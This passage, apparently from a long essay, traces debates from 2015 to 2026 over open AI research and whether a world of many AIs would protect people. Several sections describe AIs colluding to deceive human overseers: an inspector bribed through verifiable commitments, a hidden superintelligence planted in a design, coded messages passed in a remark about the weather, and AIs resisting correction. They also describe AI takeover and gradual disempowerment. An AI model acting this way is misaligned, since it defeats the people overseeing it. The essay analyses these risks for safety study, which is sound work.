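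Alexander came closest to arguing that attack is easier than defence in this story, where owning a bomb does nothing to protect a household from its neighbour's. But he did not show that AI is like this, and since his bombs go off by accident, the story is more about carelessness than aggression. He also wrote that nuclear weapons had spread to countries from Israel to North Korea and that things were "pretty okay". That gives Altman some support, but only for a handful of governments holding a dangerous technology, not every household.

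Alexander thought people should worry about careless developers rather than Dr. Evil. He wrote that if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, that would be better news than people had a right to expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her. If she publishes her results, he can download them and switch on a superintelligence while she is still testing. Openness would therefore let the most careless person in the world decide when to switch one on, which is the multiplication claim applied to everyone who downloads the research.

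Altman might reply that other people's AIs would stop Dr. Amoral's. Alexander answered that they would not have time. He agreed that a gradual takeoff would probably produce many roughly equal AIs, which people could adjust until they cooperated, and that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that case. But he expected a fast takeoff. By his account, evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. He suspected that the last stage had needed little more than bigger brains. If so, researchers who could build an AI as clever as a cow might reach superhuman intelligence mostly by simulating more neurons.

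He was partly right, because much of developers' later progress came from making models larger. But each increase in size required far more chips and money, and the progress took years.

Alexander's next objection was that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI do what its users meant. He noted that Google Maps still occasionally directed someone over a cliff, even after tens of millions of people had used it. Google could correct its program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction, since changing its goals would stop it from achieving the ones it had. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow might not help much, because a superhuman AI would have many more options. Dr. Good would need time to work on this problem, and publishing would take that time away.

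Finally, Alexander asked what danger could justify the risk of giving the research away. He pointed out that competitors had overtaken Microsoft and that governments can break up monopolies. He argued that an AI's owner could escape such limits only by becoming stronger than the American military before the government noticed. That would require a very fast takeoff, and if one is possible, he thought nobody should give the research away.

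This is a strong argument against publishing, but a monopoly could still do harm. If takeoff is fast and the AI obeys its owner, the owner could become an unaccountable ruler. Alexander considered Google's Larry Page in that role and said he would prefer constitutional government, but he thought the danger was trivial compared with human extinction.

### Bostrom on openness

People who worried about AI safety disagreed about openness. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create advanced AI and determine its values. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom tried to sort out the arguments by separating the short-run effects of openness from the long-run ones.

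He thought openness was mostly good in the short run, because more people could use existing software at little cost. The effect over a somewhat longer period was less clear, because companies that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in research but also waste less effort duplicating one another's work.

Bostrom's main long-run worry was that openness would make the race closer. Suppose making a finished AI safe takes another six months, or makes it run a hundred times slower. Only a project with a long lead could accept that delay or slowdown without losing its place. Each additional close competitor makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

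Bostrom also argued from the offence-defence balance. If a destructive microbe became cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to stop, one of many independent actors would eventually release it, perhaps by accident or in a war. He argued that a world without global coordination would be defenceless if technology favoured attackers, but he did not claim that it must.

Bostrom then considered the hope that other AIs would "hem in" one that had escaped control, and called it "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet. Laboratories that share code may also build AIs with the same flaw, so openness could produce more AIs while making them more alike. He could not say which effect would be larger. He added that if a balance among AIs did help, a single developer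 might be better at keeping them equal, although its AIs might also be more alike.

In the most favourable case Bostrom could construct, many AIs have different goals and compete for human customers as companies do, and none can seize control alone or in a coalition. He thought this might need a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, humans might seek safety by siding with a strong power, as the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe did.

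Bostrom accepted the founders' point that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. Sharing algorithms leaves influence with people who already have money if computing power is scarce, but helps small groups if ideas are scarce. He showed the second case with a deliberately simple model. Suppose an AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given one at rate r. A group of n researchers finds all of them within y years with probability (1 − e^(−rny))^k.

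If ry = 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If both must find five ideas by themselves, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If four of the ideas are already public, it is only about seven times as likely. Openness could therefore help a careless amateur as much as it helps the public, as Alexander also feared.

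Bostrom considered a compromise in which a project starts out open and becomes secretive as advanced AI approaches. The project would get the early benefits of openness and might avoid the later harms. But he pointed out that nobody can rely on openness to protect against monopoly if the project can withdraw it. By the time he published this, OpenAI's founders had already agreed in private to much the same plan.

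### Less open

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, did not dispute that openness would be dangerous in a hard takeoff, because it would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

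In this exchange, Sutskever justifies secrecy on grounds of safety and openness as a help in hiring. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a motive to select emails that helped its case. But Sutskever wrote his email more than a year before the founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars, which is good evidence that they did not invent the safety argument later to excuse a commercial decision.

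OpenAI also changed what it promised to distribute. In its launch announcement, it spoke of distributing AI itself. On a later version of its website, from when it had a staff of 60, it promised to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and distribute "AGI's benefits". One organisation with one AI could keep that promise by sharing the proceeds. But people who receive only a share of the proceeds have no AI of their own to stop one that goes wrong, so the new promise no longer provides the protection Altman had described to Levy.

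### Money and control

In 2017 the founders realised how much computing power they would need. Sutskever reported in June that researchers could now combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, which had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI later said it needed billions of dollars a year. As a non-profit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

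That July, Sutskever listed what OpenAI had to do, including "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought one new chip might put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google, and that exclusive access to another company's design could put it far ahead of everyone. The group had started out afraid that one developer would dominate AI, but it was now considering how to become dominant itself.

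The founders agreed to set up a for-profit company but disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted control at first, but said this would change quickly and he would eventually have about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and therefore thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same email, they praised Altman as a counterbalance to Musk, but told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement.

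OpenAI (2024) says that it rejected Musk's terms because unilateral control would have gone against its mission. Musk left the board in February 2018. Hibbard had raised the same problem with Yudkowsky's institute in 2003, asking who would check the people building the AI.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, made the clearest competitive argument against publishing. In January 2018 he told Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, publishing its research might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Bostrom had expected this to happen if computing power was the scarce resource.

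Alexander later said that he had not foreseen how much computing power would matter. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explained that he and other critics had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had one could run a frontier laboratory. The cost of computing makes Dr. Amoral less frightening, because he needs a data centre as well as a copy of the AI. It also weakens the founders' original argument. If ordinary users can run an AI but can't improve it, they will not have "about the same capabilities" as the company that built it.

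In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI's reason, according to the draft announcement, was that it expected to need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit.

### The Charter and GPT-2

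In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This reverses the reasoning of 2015. Musk and Altman had wanted OpenAI to exist partly so that Google would not be the only strong project. The Charter instead treats a second strong project as dangerous because it makes developers rush, as Bostrom had argued. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and the promise did not cover a reckless project in the lead. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it repeated that it would merge with a suitable organisation even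 if its investors received nothing.

The Charter also predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce OpenAI's publishing. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but at first it released only a small version. It again cited safety, though this time it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam, rather than the runaway AI of Sutskever's email. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two outside researchers had already built and released their own copy in August, so withholding the model had delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

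OpenAI released open-weight models again in August 2025 and signed the 2026 letter supporting them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) returned to the question of who would hold power over AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that he wanted power to go to the public rather than a few companies, but proposed to achieve this through wide access, not many competing providers. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new principles also omit the promise to step aside for another project.

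## Designs for a world of many AIs, 2019 to 2026, and the objection that they would collude

OpenAI's founders hoped that if most people had AI, their systems would together contain the occasional bad one, but they never explained how. From 2019, several writers tried to specify what each AI would be able to do, which others would check it, and what would keep them all from colluding against people.

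### Services instead of one agent

The most detailed design came from Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist to whom Yudkowsky had written about paperclips and staples in 2003. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a set of services, each performing a task within limited time and resources, rather than as a mind with plans for the world. An ideal translator, one of his examples, might need to know more psychology, history and chemistry than any human, yet it would still only turn one text into another. If its developers train it for both quality and low cost, the training penalizes any effort it spends on other plans.

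Drexler built this argument on Bostrom's premise that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom also held that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources. Drexler pointed out that the claim about gathering resources applies to goals that extend far into the future. A system whose goal ends with the current sentence has no use for more computers next year. Bostrom's premise implies that even a superhuman system could have such a short-term goal.

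The limits have to cover resources as well as subject matter. Drexler recalled Marvin Minsky saying around 1990 that an AI told only to play the best possible chess could turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler's own example was a system with internet access, told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, which might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid. The design therefore depends on someone setting these limits, and it doesn't address developers who fail to do so.

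AI research also consists of tasks, and Drexler expected services to take over more and more of them, including building new services. Together they could eventually do almost anything people asked for, so he called the model "comprehensive AI services". Progress could still become very fast, but it would come from an industry of tools. Hanson had argued for something similar in 2008. Drexler added that developers would have little reason to build a machine that rewrites itself, because services could supply everything it could offer.

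In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still saw no good argument for building powerful general agents, but he now thought they were easier to build than he had assumed and that people would probably build them.

*AGIs as collectives* (2020) describes a population closer to the one developers went on to create. Its members are much alike and may start as copies of one AI. Each is generally intelligent, can take on different roles, and might have large goals of its own. Nobody trains the group as a whole, so its members cooperate because it suits each of them. This could make the group hard to correct. When one agent starts to learn a new skill, it may disrupt the others' work, and the resulting fall in reward teaches it to stop trying. The essay suggests that such a group would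 probably be less single-minded than one AI of equal ability, because its members may pursue different goals, but that competition among them could still lead the whole group to behave dangerously.

### Making collusion difficult

Drexler also wanted many AIs to check one another. Some would propose answers or plans, and others would look for flaws. He did not assume that any of them was trustworthy, so he had to explain why proposers and critics would not agree to deceive people. He answered by listing conditions that make such an agreement easier or harder to keep. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 version, lists six.

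| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | only a few systems have to agree | many have to agree |
| Defectors | the plan survives if some refuse | one refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | systems share histories and goals | they differ, and some have opposing goals |
| Communication | any system can contact any other | messages pass through a few limited channels |
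| Repetition | they meet again and see one another's actions | each decision stands alone |
| Knowledge | all of them know these facts | they know little about the arrangement |

Drexler thought developers would often choose, for ordinary practical reasons, the conditions that make collusion harder. Varied proposers give better answers, independent critics catch mistakes, and a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems gives steadier results. He became a little more cautious over time. In 2019 he wrote that any one critic "could" disrupt a deception and that collusion becomes less likely as the number of systems grows. By 2025 he wrote that a critic "might" disrupt a deception and that larger numbers "can" make collusion more difficult. He had also added the limits on communication.

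Drexler's design can work if the AIs are even slightly unsure of one another, but it fails if they can become certain. Suppose twenty AIs are considering a joint deception. Each gets 1 if the deception succeeds, nothing if another AI exposes it, and a reward r, smaller than 1, for exposing it. If each of the other nineteen keeps quiet with probability s, independently, then an AI that keeps quiet gets s^19 on average. At s = 95%, that is about 0.38, so any larger reward makes exposure the better choice. The reward has to exceed about 0.83 at 99% and 0.98 at 99.9%. If the AIs are certain of one another, s is 100% and no reward smaller than 1 is enough.

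In the 2025 version, humans make the important decisions. AI systems compete to propose plans, and people choose a plan with advice from competing critics. Specialised agents then carry out the steps while other systems monitor budgets and milestones and report back. Large organisations already work much like this. The human choice would mean little if all the advisers misled people in the same way, so the design depends heavily on preventing collusion. Drexler also acknowledged that a well-designed system cannot stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, and wrote that "stable AI safety requires stable defense."

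### A constitution for AIs

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found in 1986, took its model from politics. Allison Duettmann of the institute wrote the online book *Gaming the Future* (2022) with Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller. A shorter revision, Duettmann (2024), gives voluntary cooperation as the main principle. People usually agree only to exchanges from which they expect to benefit, so voluntary exchanges tend to leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller wanted to extend this principle to AIs, whose values might be very alien. Nobody would have to decide which values were right, as long as no party could force an exchange on another.

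*Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI in the Foresight Institute's book, uses the American constitution as its example. The constitution gives each official only the power needed for the job and sets institutions with conflicting aims against one another. This makes government slower, which the chapter treats as an acceptable drawback. In its view, the framers aimed less at the best possible government than at avoiding tyranny, and AI designers should likewise concentrate on ruling out the worst outcomes.

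Software engineers already use the same idea. An operating-system core called seL4 lets each program use only the memory and functions it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one program gains little else. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which supports the same programme, reports that autonomous systems using seL4 withstood a hacking challenge from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

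Permissions are one of several tools in the scheme. A person who delegates a task to an AI can also choose which AI to use, inspect its workings, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Each tool has gaps that another may cover. For instance, permissions don't stop an AI from misusing the access it needs, so the designer should also ask whether the AI would gain from misusing it. The authors also hoped that encryption would let companies train an AI on one another's private data without handing over the data or the AI, but they admitted that this was still far too expensive on a large scale.

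The chapter also has an argument against trying to build a singleton at all. If a nuclear-armed state believes that a rival is about to build an AI that will rule the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible. This is a serious objection to an open race for a singleton, but a world of many AIs could face the same danger whenever one of them seemed about to pull ahead.

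The constitutional model has a weakness that the chapter addresses only by calling the Constitution imperfect. Its checks and balances coexisted with slavery for more than seventy years, because enslaved people held none of the powers that were checking one another. A balance among AIs could leave humans in a similar position. The chapter does raise the concern that AIs would be better than people at hiding their intentions. Humans feel shame and often show it, which helps keep them honest. The chapter also cites an experiment in which one AI passed inside information to another in a remark about the weather.

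### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34 he considered a world of twenty superintelligences with different goals and, as in his 2003 letter to Drexler, expected them to make a deal that left humanity out. He argued that humans could not join the deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

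Point 35 argued against schemes in which one AI checks another. Suppose one AI, which secretly wants staples, designs some nanotechnology, and another, which secretly wants paperclips, inspects the design. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve. Yudkowsky also gave a simpler version, in which the designer hides a new superintelligence in the design where the inspector would find it but the humans would not. The new superintelligence has instructions to divide the universe between the designer and the inspector.

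These examples show how such AIs could trust each other to keep a deal. The AIs also get around some of Drexler's precautions. They need no private channel, because the design carries the offer, and they do not need to meet again. The designer does not have to know what the inspector wants. In the calculation above, each AI would be almost certain of the other's behaviour, so hardly any reward would be enough to make it speak up.

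In 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had described another way for AIs to establish trust. He built on Tim Freeman's suggestion for how one AI could prove to another what program it runs. Two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a new one, confirm that it runs the program they agreed on, and then hand over everything they own to it. The new AI's goals would combine theirs, weighted by their bargaining power. Even enemies could gain from merging if a war would destroy resources they could otherwise share. For example, if a war between two equal AIs would destroy a fifth of their combined resources, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting and 50% from merging.

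In 2019 Dai applied this to Hanson's argument that robots would respect human property because they would rely on the same law to keep peace among themselves. If AIs can merge easily, they have a better way to keep the peace and no need for a law that also covers humans. A merger of all the leading AIs would also produce a singleton in Bostrom's sense, without any of them winning a race.

The argument is weaker for AIs like today's. Nobody can read a language model's goals from its parameters, and it may not have a tidy list of goals. An AI that inspected another might be unsure of the other's goals, or of whether the other was running the program it had shown. Copies of the same model could be an exception, because each could guess, without a proof, what the others would do. Drexler had included similarity among his warning signs for this reason.

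One commenter on the forum LessWrong compared the AIs to the European powers, which fought one another constantly but divided other continents among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter argued that a Native American who reasoned like Hanson might have planned to sign treaties with these powers and rely on their balance of power, and would have been "disastrously wrong". The Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885 fits this description, since fourteen governments agreed there on rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler taking part.

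But rivalry among the powers sometimes helped the weaker side. Ethiopia obtained rifles from competing European suppliers and defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Siam lost territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. Both countries had something the powers wanted or feared, but people may have nothing comparable to offer a superintelligence.

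Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about this on LessWrong in November 2022. Drexler complained that people were dismissing promising safety methods because of an assumption about collusion that nobody had spelled out. Yudkowsky answered that no formal proof was likely, but that it was hubris to expect to trick much cleverer entities into betraying one another when all of them would do better by cooperating. He granted that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

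Drexler proposed to have such systems design defences, test them against attacks planned by other AIs, and help people build them before stronger AIs arrived. Yudkowsky thought it would be safer, though still not safe, to use one AI that thought only about nanotechnology, because an AI that looks for deception in other AIs has to understand deception. Much of their disagreement was about time, because Drexler's approach requires people to finish the defences while AIs are still too weak to make binding deals.

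Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, replied to both Foresight and Yudkowsky and expected the truth to lie between their views. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs would have better tools for cooperating with one another than with people. They might exchange complex ideas without putting them into words, or settle in seconds a negotiation that would take humans days. He compared humans to cats, which have trained people to feed them and take them to the vet. But people also talk to one another and organise to have cats spayed, and cats cannot influence that decision.

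McCluskey disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that AIs of roughly human ability probably wouldn't be especially good at this kind of cooperation, because evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, while developers select AIs mostly for other things. He therefore expected some time to pass before AIs behaved almost as one agent, though he couldn't say how long or what people would gain from the delay.

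He also thought that Foresight had put too much weight on the word "voluntary". A large population of AIs could give off enough waste heat to make the Earth less habitable for people. He asked whether that would count as an involuntary interaction, and who would decide. He also did not accept that AIs with a single shared goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. Some companies give their employees shares so that everyone wants higher profits, and then leave employees freer to decide how to increase profits.

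McCluskey considered a case in which plurality would work very well, where people build a huge number of AIs whose goals approximate human values, each with random mistakes. If the mistakes are independent and the AIs have equal bargaining power, the mistakes cancel out in whatever the AIs agree on. But he thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly independent mistakes, and even a moderate correlation would leave much of the error in place. With independent mistakes, the combined error of a thousand AIs would be about 3% of a single AI's. If any two AIs' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the combined error is 55% of a single AI's, and adding more AIs hardly reduces it.

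He found Drexler's precautions more promising and gave them a 50% chance of providing enough time to reach a more stable solution. They take money and effort, and he doubted that an ordinary software developer would bother with them unless people were already worried about collusion. Drexler had expected them to appeal to developers for practical reasons.

### Competition without collusion

Even if the AIs never cooperate against people, competition among them could be enough to cause a disaster. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this in 2021 with several stories about what he called a "production web".

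In one of them, companies adopt AI assistants that recommend business decisions. The assistants can also manage staff directly, and firms gradually replace managers, including chief executives. Firms that hold back make slower decisions and lose business, so nearly all firms automate. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction, electricity and robotic manufacturing, until together they can operate without anybody else. One of these companies then automates engineering too, and human workers retire on generous terms.

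For a while this looks like a success, because people can buy many goods very cheaply. Then the companies switch to digital currencies because human banks are too slow, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Company boards can no longer tell whether their firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts that judge companies by what consumers pay can find nothing wrong. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep using up land, water and air until humans can no longer survive.

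Critch told the story again with engineering automated before management, and it ended the same way. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter who fills each role. If one firm decides to spare people at some cost to itself, a rival takes its customers, so the companies do keep one another in check, but in a way that works against any company that slows down for people's sake.

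If the automated firms started with 1% of the economy and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 5%, they would produce more than half of everything in the twenty-second year, without any firm attacking another. Everyone else would be almost three times as rich by then, so falling behind would not in itself hurt anybody. Hanson's comfortable pensioners could live in such a world. In Critch's story, people are harmed only because the companies also take things that people need to live, and nobody can stop them.

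That last step may depend on the AIs being misaligned. The companies in Critch's scenario pursue opaque goals left over from their early training. If their software reliably did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to leave the drinking water alone. But each owner might still fear losing to a rival that gave no such order, as happens with pollution today. Governments usually deal with pollution by imposing a rule on every firm at once, but the governments in Critch's scenario no longer know what the firms are doing. Critch's point was that the global economy could ruin people without scheming. Drexler had observed in 2019 that it seeks resources and preserves itself without having a will, but he offered this partly as a reason not to treat it as a scheming agent.

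In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the argument beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They wrote that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill those roles, people lose influence that they never had to vote for or write into law.

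The paper compared the future state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also listen to its citizens less. The systems could also weaken one another's protections. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made media can make the change seem normal. None of this requires a sudden takeover or a secret agreement among AIs.

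At the start, people would still have formal rights, which they could use to secure a lasting share of the new wealth while they had influence. Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund and remained a democracy, so the outcome isn't inevitable. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that people would have to make such arrangements early. The paper's argument is also a problem for anyone who wants every person to have their own aligned AI, because each AI could serve its owner faithfully while competition steadily reduced what all the owners could ask for.

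### Recent defences

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* answers mainly by comparing the dangers of many AIs with those of centralisation. It grants that a world of many AIs could spread dangerous technology, remain unstable and trap people in situations where everyone acts against the common interest, but argues that the dangers of centralisation have been examined much less. A central authority could fix its values permanently, stop innovating, or attract ruthless people who compete to run it. An attacker would need to capture only one organisation. And a single organisation would probably put less effort into catching a deceptive AI than thousands of outside testers would.

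These are good reasons to distrust a singleton under human control, and they recall the complaints that OpenAI's founders made about Google and then about one another. They are a weaker answer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose scenario has nobody in charge. The essay argues only that people should study such futures more, and it invites applications for grants from the Foresight Institute.

It also proposes a remedy for the common traps. A personal AI could find useful deals for its owner, negotiate them and help to enforce them. If these AIs could read one another's code, each could check that the others would keep their promises, and large groups might reach agreements that are impossible today. Yudkowsky and Dai worried about this same ability. It would harm people if the AIs bargained for themselves instead of faithfully for their owners, so the proposal depends on first solving much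 of the alignment problem.

In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge examined whether a world of many AIs would last. He thought a singleton required fairly unusual conditions. The leading AI would have to improve itself many times before its rivals caught up, but training a new model takes three to six months. If the leader is six months ahead and each round of improvement takes three months, it completes two rounds before they catch up. If each round raises its capability by half, it ends up 2.25 times as capable as it was at the start. With weekly rounds, it would end up nearly 38,000 times as capable. The acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic would increase the gain from each round, even if training still took months.

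Millidge also considered an AI that took the lead and kept growing faster than the rest. In strategy games against a computer, a player who gets ahead usually stays ahead, because more land brings more people, science and soldiers. But in games among several human players, the weaker ones often unite against the leader, and the game settles into two alliances of nearly equal strength. Millidge expected AIs to do the same, since a leader that could defeat any single rival might still lose to several at once. His argument assumes that the rivals can combine their strengths well, and their alliance would protect only those it wanted to protect. Millidge also noted that the AIs could end their stalemate by dividing the universe in proportion to their strength, which is the deal Yudkowsky had feared.

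Millidge's better argument for plurality was that people could learn from mistakes. If the first powerful AI will control everything, its makers have to align it correctly without a trial, but if it is one of many, they can study its faults and improve the next one. He doubted that researchers in 2015 could have worked out how to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, whereas a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well. Trial and error helps only if the mistakes are survivable. He thought a society of mostly aligned AIs could contain a few bad ones, as human societies contain criminals, unless attack turned out to be much easier than defence.

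He also pointed out that strong defences against a misaligned AI prevent a well-aligned one from removing its dangerous rivals. The better people protect themselves against a takeover, the more likely they are to end up with many AIs, good and bad, for a very long time.

Over that time, competition could weaken the good AIs' values, as Millidge conceded. Suppose a selfish AI reinvests everything and doubles in size each year, while another spends a tenth of its gains on people and grows by 90%. If they start equal, the selfish one is ten times as large after 45 years. An AI that cared about people could keep up by reinvesting everything now and helping them later, since its growth wouldn't depend on its reasons for reinvesting, but people would need food and water in the meantime. A tax on every AI would remove the selfish one's advantage, but the AIs would have to enforce it on one another,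 using the same ability to cooperate that Yudkowsky expected them to turn against people.

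## Many AIs as protection against concentrated power, 2023 to 2026

Drexler and Yudkowsky had argued about what a population of AIs might do to people. From 2023, many advocates of plurality were more afraid of the people who would control the AIs, whether a few companies, a government or a single ruler. OpenAI's founders had privately worried about the same thing in 2017. The advocates expected each AI to do what its owner wanted, so AIs no longer had to detect hidden goals in one another to keep one another in check. Instead, the AIs of good owners would defeat those of bad owners.

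### "My good AI against your bad AI"

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against what he considered a panic about AI. He discussed five feared risks and accepted only one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He dismissed the idea that an AI would decide to kill people, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

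He thought a ban was hopeless. Anyone could learn to build AI from free courses and open-source programs, so enforcement would take a world government that monitored every computer. He wanted the authorities to enforce existing criminal law and to use AI for defence, arguing that the capabilities that make AI dangerous "in the hands of bad guys" also make it powerful in the hands of good ones.

Andreessen's example was fake video, which people could counter by signing real recordings cryptographically. A signature works however convincing the forgeries become. An engineered virus is harder to defend against, because the attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders must detect the virus, develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people. Andreessen assumed that defence is about as easy as attack and that defenders have time to respond, and equal capability gives good protection only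 if both are true.

He also assumed that AI will obey its owner, but the toaster comparison doesn't establish that. A chess program will take an undefended queen even though it isn't alive and has no desires. An AI could similarly pursue a goal that nobody intended.

Andreessen expected the market to keep AI from concentrating in a few hands, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody, as Tesla did when it moved from expensive sports cars to cheaper models. This argument is good as long as selling an AI earns more than using it, but it is weaker for a company like Hanson's imaginary UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself. Andreessen didn't want a balance between countries. He called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all and wanted the West to win the race, which would leave competition among Western companies as the only check.

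Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for open models. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulation, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He warned of a "catastrophe" in which a few companies would control AI. In March 2024 he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

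The journalist Billy Perrigo had interviewed LeCun for TIME a few weeks earlier. In *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, Perrigo asked what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun answered. He said smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would take away. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere and that the police still have the legal monopoly.

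LeCun's answer depends on the good AIs being "smarter". If everyone downloads the same model, the good copies are no smarter than the bad ones, so any advantage they have would have to come from more computers or more people. That is plausible when a government or a large company faces a lone criminal, but much less so when it faces a hostile state. If trusted institutions instead hold the strongest AIs, power is less widely spread than LeCun's defence of open models suggests.

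The comparison with guns is also limited by scale. Police often arrive after the shooting, and a society can survive that because each gunman kills a limited number of people. The analogy therefore supports LeCun's position for harms of about that size, but gives little reason for confidence about a pandemic.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin took a position between Andreessen's optimism and the fear of AI. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought that the direction of technology mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead it in the right direction.

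OpenAI's board had just fired Sam Altman and then taken him back after the staff threatened to leave. Buterin thought the episode showed the danger of relying on five people who made decisions on secret information and explained little. He saw "far too many plans to save the world" that involved giving a small group extreme power and hoping they would use it wisely.

Buterin also had a specific reason to think AI would make bad rulers worse. According to a Chinese proverb, the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even a despot has limited reach and attention, and must delegate to people who may not carry out every order. Modern transport had already extended rulers' reach, and AI could remove the limit on their attention. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that 500 people, or even five, could use similar methods to control a country.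 A ruler with an army of robots would not depend on soldiers who could refuse to fire.

Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, especially ones people can use without relying on a central authority. His model was Switzerland, where mountains helped the country stay free while its cantons kept much of the power. He thought good government had done much worse on the open Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy.

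Buterin divided defensive technology into four areas: macro physical defense, micro physical defense, cyber defense and info defense. He distinguished the last two by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

| Area | Main threats | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | war, broken supply chains | satellite internet, local production of necessities |
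| Biological | natural and engineered pandemics | air filtering, early detection, locally made vaccines |
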